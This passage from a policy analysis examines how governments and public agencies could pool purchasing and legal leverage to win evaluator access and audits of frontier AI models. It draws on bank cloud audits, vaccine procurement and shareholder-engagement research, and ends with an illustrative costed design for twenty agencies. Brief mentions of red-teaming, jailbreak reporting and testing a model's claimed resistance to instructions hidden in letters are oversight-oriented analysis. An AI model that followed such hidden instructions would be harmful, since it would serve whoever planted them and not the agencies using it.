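Once the treaty applied, a member that left would lose trade with a fifth of the world economy if the restrictions fell on every country outside it. But that is a weak deterrent for a country that trades mostly with the United States. Canada, one of the Call's most active supporters, sends roughly three-quarters of its goods exports there.

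### Would a country do better on its own?

Leicht mainly advises most countries to make "compute for access" agreements. A government helps a provider build or finance data centres, and in return gets guaranteed use of the provider's models for itself and for local firms. The case for this is fairly strong. A country that waits for a coalition to form may spend years with weaker AI than its competitors and the criminals attacking its networks have. Buying from an American provider now also costs far less than building a rival.

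Britain's experience supports this argument, since its own lobbying seems to have restored its early access to American models. There is no sign that the September call has gained any country access to a model.

Leicht thinks the United States should remain the preferred partner but accepts that some countries will do well by playing it off against China. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, and nobody can remotely switch off a copy that a ministry has downloaded. But these models are usually a generation behind the best, and a country that depended on them would have no guarantee that the next one would also be free. Any country can download them without an agreement, so they are a weak reason to align with Beijing.

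An American provider can guarantee Norway a share of its computing power for ten years, but it can't guarantee that the US government will let Norwegians use its next model. Leicht writes that in June American officials didn't seriously consider the effects on allies. A guarantee signed by the US government would be stronger, but this administration or a later one could still break it. Hosting a provider's data centre gives a country something to bargain with. The country couldn't run the provider's model without the weights, but it might be able to run another model on the chips.

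Several countries behind the Call had already made their own AI agreements. The United Arab Emirates and Norway are both sites for Stargate, OpenAI's programme of large data-centre projects. Estonia arranged in 2025 for OpenAI to supply ChatGPT to its secondary schools. In December 2025, Singapore joined Japan, South Korea and others in Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on secure supply chains for AI. None of the countries had promised the others not to make such agreements.

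OpenAI's agreements with individual governments can still work like side deals. Suppose the 20 countries jointly threatened to stop buying from OpenAI until it accepted an evaluator of their choice. A government with an OpenAI data centre under construction would have more to lose than the rest, and OpenAI would know it. A government with guaranteed access would also gain less from any access the group won. Either government could weaken the coalition without leaving it, just by arguing for waiting another month.

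PAHO's lowest-price clause suggests one remedy. In the earlier example, discounts for three of eight customers cost the provider 0.3% of its revenue. If a clause required it to offer all eight the same discount, the cost would rise to 0.8%, and no customer would have to leave the coalition to benefit. Countries could ask for a similar clause on access, so that if a provider gave one member's institute a model three weeks before release, it would have to give the other members' institutes access at the same time.

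But the coalition would need leverage to get the provider to accept the clause. Members would also have to see each other's contracts. PAHO publishes the prices it pays for vaccines, whereas AI agreements often involve business secrets and national security. And a provider can easily reward a country in ways that no clause covers, such as by choosing it for a new research office.

### What the smallest states have done together

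A country with three officials working on AI can't send one to every meeting in Paris, Geneva and New York. For such countries a regional or UN group may be the only practical way to take part. Several groups have published guidance on AI, but only some have also built something their members can use.

The Forum of Small States is an informal group at the UN, founded by Singapore in 1992, with more than a hundred members. Its *AI Playbook for Small States*, written under the lead of Singapore and Rwanda and released in 2024, collects members' experience of developing and governing AI. Singapore has also trained officials from other small states. Trained officials can ask a provider better questions, but the Forum has no common budget for buying AI and has made no joint demand on a provider. Its main strength is that more than half of the UN's members belong to it, which would matter if the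 General Assembly ever voted on the institution the Call proposes.

ASEAN's members published a voluntary guide to AI governance in 2024 and later extended it to generative AI. In October 2025 their leaders endorsed an ASEAN AI Safety Network to connect experts and build testing skills across the region. The members have also been negotiating a binding agreement on the digital economy, which could one day include common rules for buying AI. So far, most of the region's joint testing has come through Singapore's work with partner institutes, described earlier. Singapore was the only ASEAN member among the Call's first signatories.

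Singapore's role in both groups makes pooling easier but riskier. It has paid for work that poorer neighbours could not have done, and they had little reason to refuse. Neither group would have an obvious replacement if Singapore's priorities changed or it decided that its own arrangements with the United States mattered more.

The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024. In April 2025, governments meeting in Kigali backed a plan to raise 60 billion dollars for an Africa AI Fund from public, private and charitable sources. Of the Union's 55 members, only Kenya and South Africa signed the September call at its launch, and Sierra Leone later signed the Paris declaration.

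African governments have bought together before. During the pandemic they set up the African Vaccine Acquisition Trust, which in March 2021 ordered 220 million doses from Johnson & Johnson, with an option on 180 million more. Afreximbank, a pan-African trade bank, provided a guarantee of up to 2 billion dollars, so the company didn't have to rely on dozens of separate treasuries to pay. This arrangement solved much the same problem as PAHO's Revolving Fund, and the governments put it in place within months.

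The guarantee got them a contract but not priority for delivery. That summer, while most Africans were still waiting for a first dose, Johnson & Johnson shipped millions of doses bottled at a plant in South Africa to Europe. South Africa had given up, in its own contract with the company, its right to block such exports. After African leaders protested, the European Commission and Johnson & Johnson agreed to end the shipments, and the plant's later doses went to Africa.

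## What the groups with leverage had in common

The African governments got their vaccine contract by offering Johnson & Johnson a large sale with guaranteed payment. The prospect of winning or losing a sale also mattered in most of the other cases where a group changed what a provider did. The table compares all eight cases. Two of them have two rows each because they include efforts with very different results. One case covers web certificates and European AI standards, and the other covers PAHO's vaccine fund and the September Call. "Provider" here also covers the certificate authorities, vaccine makers and open-source maintainers that the groups dealt with.

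| Case | What members pooled | Source of access | Who paid | Non-contributors | Cost to the provider of refusing | What the provider changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European bank audits | Auditors' time | Contract terms that EU law requires | Each bank, for its own staff | Saw no findings and needed other assurance | Sales for banks' important work | Lets a joint team in regularly |
| AI Evaluator Forum | A standard and a public letter | Goodwill, then contracts | Mostly donors | Could accept weaker terms | Some credibility | Let evaluators in, but not because of the letter |
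| Open-source security funds | Money and engineers | Public code | A few large companies | Used the software anyway | Help that maintainers wanted | Repaired more flaws |
| Red-teaming | Attacks and flaw reports | Goodwill | Providers, governments and other sponsors | Saw rankings but few attacks | Some reputation | Little on public record |
| Web certificates | Evidence and a list of trusted authorities | Public logs and browser makers' rules | Browser makers and volunteers | Copied the list for free | Most of its customers | Logged certificates; two authorities left the business |
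| European AI standards | Experts' time | Membership of national bodies | Members, with some EU money | Had to follow rules that others wrote | A harder way to prove compliance | Little so far |
| Government institutes | Test methods and languages | Public weights; separate national agreements | Each government | Could use the published methods | Nothing | Nothing, and members made no joint demand |
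| European Union | Enforcement powers and a market | Law, though ENISA got in by invitation | EU budget | No state could opt out | Fines or the loss of the EU market | Most large providers signed the Code of Practice |
| PAHO vaccine fund | Orders | Contract | Each country, for its own doses | Often paid more | Orders from about 40 countries and territories | Gave every member the same price |
| September Call | Signatures | None | Nobody | Lost nothing | Nothing | Nothing visible |

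Bank audits, web certificates and the vaccine fund show the clearest changes. In all three, a provider that refused would have lost sales it wanted, and had good reason to expect that loss. The evaluators and the government institutes had at least as much skill, but a provider could turn them down without losing much.

### Legal rights and gatekeepers

A legal right of access explains the bank audits well. The big cloud companies resisted inspections until they wanted to sell to customers for whom the law required inspections for important work in the cloud. WCIT notes that the London banks also relied on EU and UK legislation.

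American banks have weaker rights but still got some of what they asked for. The American Bankers Association and other financial groups asked Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft to describe each cloud service and its dependencies in more detail, and to give customers evidence that they test how well their services cope with failures. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), the association's own magazine, some of the companies publicly adopted the recommendations and others quietly built them into their products. The companies had commented on the recommendations beforehand, so the final list may contain little that they strongly disliked. Providing better documents is also much less of a burden than letting outsiders examine a data centre. A law probably matters most when a group wants something the provider doesn't want to give.

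The browser makers are the best evidence for the power of a gatekeeper. Symantec and Entrust could not sell certificates that Chrome rejected. The banks' supervisors are milder gatekeepers. They can stop a bank from using a cloud service for important work, and that power gave the banks' audit rights much of their force.

The European Commission has an even stronger power over AI models, but so far it has publicly only asked questions and issued warnings. This is partly because it has had the power for just four months. Providers also have some reason to doubt that it would recall a model that European businesses rely on.

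### What kept members contributing

European banks join pooled audits because they must check their suppliers, and doing it separately costs more. PAHO's members don't have to use its vaccine fund and can buy elsewhere. Most have stayed because of the price, so a benefit that only members receive can keep a group together as well as a duty can. A duty doesn't guarantee that members will pay enough. All 27 EU states contribute to the AI Office, and it still has only 36 people to evaluate frontier models.

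Some groups relied on one or two large members that smaller ones could hardly have replaced. Britain and Singapore did much of the institutes' testing, and the US government has long paid for the CVE catalogue of software flaws. The European banks, however, have managed without a dominant payer. Companies that can pay also don't always do so. Dozens could have paid for OpenSSL's developers, but none did until after Heartbleed.

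A generous member doesn't necessarily give the group leverage either. The government institutes didn't try to use any, and it would be unfair to count that as a failure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes the network's work as strengthening the science behind evaluations. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should help other middle powers to cooperate. Britain has the testing staff to be useful, but the countries it would lead want access to American models, and Britain's own access depends on the US government.

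### Rival providers and the home state

Competition helped to bring about some offers of access. Altman promised employee-level access after Amodei had done so, and OpenAI offered the European Commission a model while Anthropic was still keeping ENISA waiting. Cloud companies also compete over audits. Urbas advertised Google's 2020 remote audit as something no other cloud provider had done that year.

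But a provider that acts only to keep up with a rival can stop when the publicity fades. As Mowshowitz notes, "no one was forcing" OpenAI to admit evaluators, so nobody could make it deliver the access Altman had promised. Competition also didn't move every provider. By August 2026, Anthropic had an open channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks, but Meta and SpaceXAI still had no proper programme for jailbreak reports.

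The home state's consent seems to have been necessary for the groups' leverage but not the source of it. When Washington objected, the British institute had to wait for new models, and the June suspension held up ENISA. When Washington withdrew its objections, both got roughly what the providers had already been willing to give them. The American institute, CAISI, is part of the standards agency NIST, which wrote in February that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the institutes' network (NIST, 2026), so other members can't expect it to take their side against an American provider.

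The bank audits are the exception, because there is no sign that the auditors needed the US government's permission. AWS counted its 2023 audit as the fifth in an annual series, and part of the work took place in Virginia. A government has less reason to worry about foreigners reading a cloud company's records than about foreigners testing a model that can break into computers.

### Did more members help?

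Having more participants made the work cheaper for the European banks and made the red-teaming competitions more likely to attract an exceptional attacker. PAHO's members got lower prices by ordering doses together, although the number of doses probably mattered more than the number of countries.

Examples of a provider giving way because a group was large are much harder to find. More than 100 people signed the evaluators' letter, and the SAFE alliance for reporting AI incidents has more than 120 members, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still haven't joined the alliance. The President of the Republic of Finland has left the September Call open for other leaders to endorse. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) pointed out that the United States and China are missing, and ten more signatures from countries without a frontier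 provider would not change that.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that countries that can't match American or Chinese AI on their own can keep "meaningful technological agency" if they act collectively. That may well be true if they pool purchases or legal powers, but none of the eight cases shows that signatures alone are enough.

### What 1,077 shareholder campaigns add

Eight cases can't settle which explanation is right, especially because several causes usually acted together. The European banks, for example, had a right of access, a duty to audit and a supervisor who could block the sale, all from the same body of rules, and nobody knows how they would have done with only one of these. The cases all left a public record, so a coalition that fell apart after two meetings would not be among them. Many of the accounts of what providers changed also come from the providers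 themselves.

*Coordinated Engagements* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2026) studied a larger sample of groups, made up of shareholders who pressed companies to do better on matters such as carbon emissions and corruption. The groups worked through the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investors' network that began in 2006 with UN support. In 31 projects that started between 2007 and 2015, 224 investment organisations from 24 countries approached 960 listed companies.

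An "engagement" is one group's dialogue with one company. The average engagement involved 26 investors and lasted about two years. PRI recorded success or failure for 1,077 engagements. In many projects, it scored the company's policies and disclosures before and after the engagement and counted any increase as a success.

In 16 of the projects, all investors had equal responsibilities. In the other 15, one or more lead investors acted as the company's point of contact, invited others to join and reported back to PRI, while the rest gave more limited support. PRI chose the structure, so whether a group had a lead didn't depend only on whether an investor volunteered.

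Engagements with a lead investor succeeded 72.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% for those without one. After adjusting for differences between the companies and between the groups, Dimson and colleagues found that having a lead raised the success rate by 23 to 31 percentage points.

PRI introduced leads gradually from 2010, so later groups might have done better for some other reason. The researchers looked separately at projects that began between 2010 and mid-2012, when PRI was using both structures. Leads still helped, though less. The researchers also searched the leaderless groups for investors who resembled the usual leads, but having such a member made no clear difference. An able member seems to help much more when the group has formally made it the lead.

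The groups with leads succeeded more than twice as often as those without, and size does not explain the difference. The groups with leads held an average of 1.4% of the target company's shares and the others 1.3%, and the leaderless groups had more members and managed more money in total. A lead from the target's own country raised the success rate by another 23.6 percentage points, probably because it had local knowledge. A group of foreign agencies dealing with an American provider would find that advantage hard to copy.

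Simply joining forces seems to help. In their earlier study of a single investor, the same researchers found that 45.2% of its joint engagements on environmental and social issues succeeded, compared with 2.8% of those it undertook alone. The investor presumably didn't choose at random which companies to approach with others, so working with others may not explain the whole difference.

It's unclear how much of this applies to AI. A company could often raise its score by publishing a better policy, which is a much smaller concession than opening a model's internals to outsiders. Shareholders also own part of the company, unlike a ministry that buys a model. The finding about leads should transfer more easily, because it concerns how a group divides its own work. The September Call, for example, gave no country the job of asking each provider what it had done in response.

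### Signs that a group is failing

A group has a free-riding problem if the same few members pay every year and the work nearly stops when one of them hesitates, as happened to the CVE catalogue in 2025. Low participation is another sign. Only 13% of PRI's 1,733 members joined any of the engagements in the study, even though PRI paid for research and coordination. Members who had joined one engagement were less likely to join another, and Dimson and colleagues suspect that some joined mainly to look active.

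Side deals are harder to spot because most commercial contracts are secret. It is a warning sign if a member can't show the others its contract, or starts arguing for delay after a private meeting with the provider. The provider's home state can also make offers. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported in November on Washington's effort to strengthen an AI alliance it leads. A government that joined such an alliance might become less willing to make demands of American companies.

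A group can test whether it depends on a provider by asking what it would lose if it published a damning report. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, and these companies have given it access to their models. METR also gives technical help to the European AI Office. Experts are so scarce that a regulator's advisers may need a provider's goodwill for their other work. Anthropic sensibly says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, but an evaluator without equity can still want to be invited back.

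An empty joint statement is easy to recognise because it has no date, budget or consequence, and a provider can welcome it without doing anything differently. A provider may also say it has adopted a group's proposal while implementing little of it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

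### A design for twenty agencies

Suppose twenty mid-sized public agencies, such as tax offices and hospital authorities, buy the same model. The figures below are invented and are in euros per year.

| Item | Each agency | All twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the model | 2 million | 40 million |
| Provider's profit from that spending | 1 million | 20 million |
| Benefit from a good audit | 0.5 million | 10 million |
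| Dues for the audit | 0.15 million | 3 million |
| Keeping a fallback supplier | 0.2 million | 4 million |

The dues pay for eight technical staff (1.6 million), computing and travel (0.6 million), specialist tests by outside evaluators (0.5 million), and legal and office costs (0.3 million). Apollo Research assigned six people to its pilot at OpenAI, so six of the eight staff could work inside the provider and the other two with the agencies. The agencies could employ the staff through a non-profit association, the form the banks' audit group takes, according to AWS.

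Keeping the staff may be difficult. Bak-Coleman imagines the company offering to quadruple an evaluator's salary in the middle of an evaluation. The agencies should therefore require a waiting period before a team member can work for the provider.

Before each audit, the team would write down what it wants to find out. The AI Security Institute says the government institutes agree on this practice. Apollo Research recommends testing specific safety claims that a developer has made. For example, if the provider claims that its model ignores instructions hidden in letters from the public, a tax office has good reason to want that claim tested.

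All twenty contracts would include the same audit clause. It would give the joint team access to test reports, incident records and staff, and give the provider thirty days to request redactions for a short list of reasons. The European Banking Federation's *Cloud auditing* covers only cloud providers that a bank hires directly. An agency may instead buy the model through a cloud company, so the clause would have to bind both that company and the model's provider.

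The agencies won't reliably pay, for the reasons given in the opening section. An agency that drops out saves 0.15 million euros and raises the dues of each of the other 19 by only about 7,900 euros. Even if thirteen dropped out, the remaining seven would each pay about 0.43 million euros and still gain.

Reserving some benefits for agencies that pay would help, but a law barring any agency from renewing its contract without an independent audit would work better. If a narrow audit of its own would cost an agency 1 million, dropping out would cost it 0.85 million more than staying in. The group should also appoint a lead agency with written duties. It could waive the lead's dues, which would again cost the others about 7,900 euros each.

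Suppose that accepting the clause would cost the provider 8 million a year in staff time, delay and the risk of leaks. Losing eight agencies would reduce its profit by the same amount, so at least nine must be ready to leave for refusal to cost it more than acceptance. A fallback supplier makes their threat believable. Each agency would already do some of its work on a second model, so that its staff knew how to switch. Using the second model costs more than the audit, but it also protects the agency if the main model fails.

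The provider could offer agencies side deals, such as a 20% discount, which would cost it 0.4 million per agency. If all twenty agencies can leave, it gains nothing from this, because discounts for all of them would cost 8 million, as much as accepting the clause. But if only twelve have paid for a fallback, the provider could buy off seven for 2.8 million and lose 5 million when the other five left. The total of 7.8 million is slightly less than accepting the clause would cost. Agencies that don't pay for a fallback therefore make the whole group easier to split.

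A rule against side deals would require each agency to show the others its contract and any new offer. Each contract would also entitle the agency to any better price or earlier access that another of the twenty received. The provider would have to agree to that term, so during the first negotiation the agencies would have to rely on being open with each other.

They would also have to act at the same time. If their contracts last three years and expire on different dates, only six or seven come up for renewal in a typical year, which is fewer than the nine they need. They should align their contracts' end dates before making any demands.

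The threat fails if the provider can quickly sell 60% of the freed computing power to other customers at the same profit, because losing all twenty agencies would then cost it only 8 million. It also fails if other customers would demand the same audit and push the provider's cost above 20 million. The agencies spend 40 million a year, which might win them an annual audit but could hardly make a provider delay a release. The European Commission could fine Google's parent company more than 200 times that amount.

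The procurement law would help here too. If it covered every public body in the country, the provider would risk losing its contracts with all of them by refusing.

Neither the law nor the contracts could keep the model running if the US government suspended foreign access again. A fallback from another American provider might become unavailable on the same day. For their most important work, the agencies should choose a fallback with public weights that they can run on their own computers, even if it is a generation behind.
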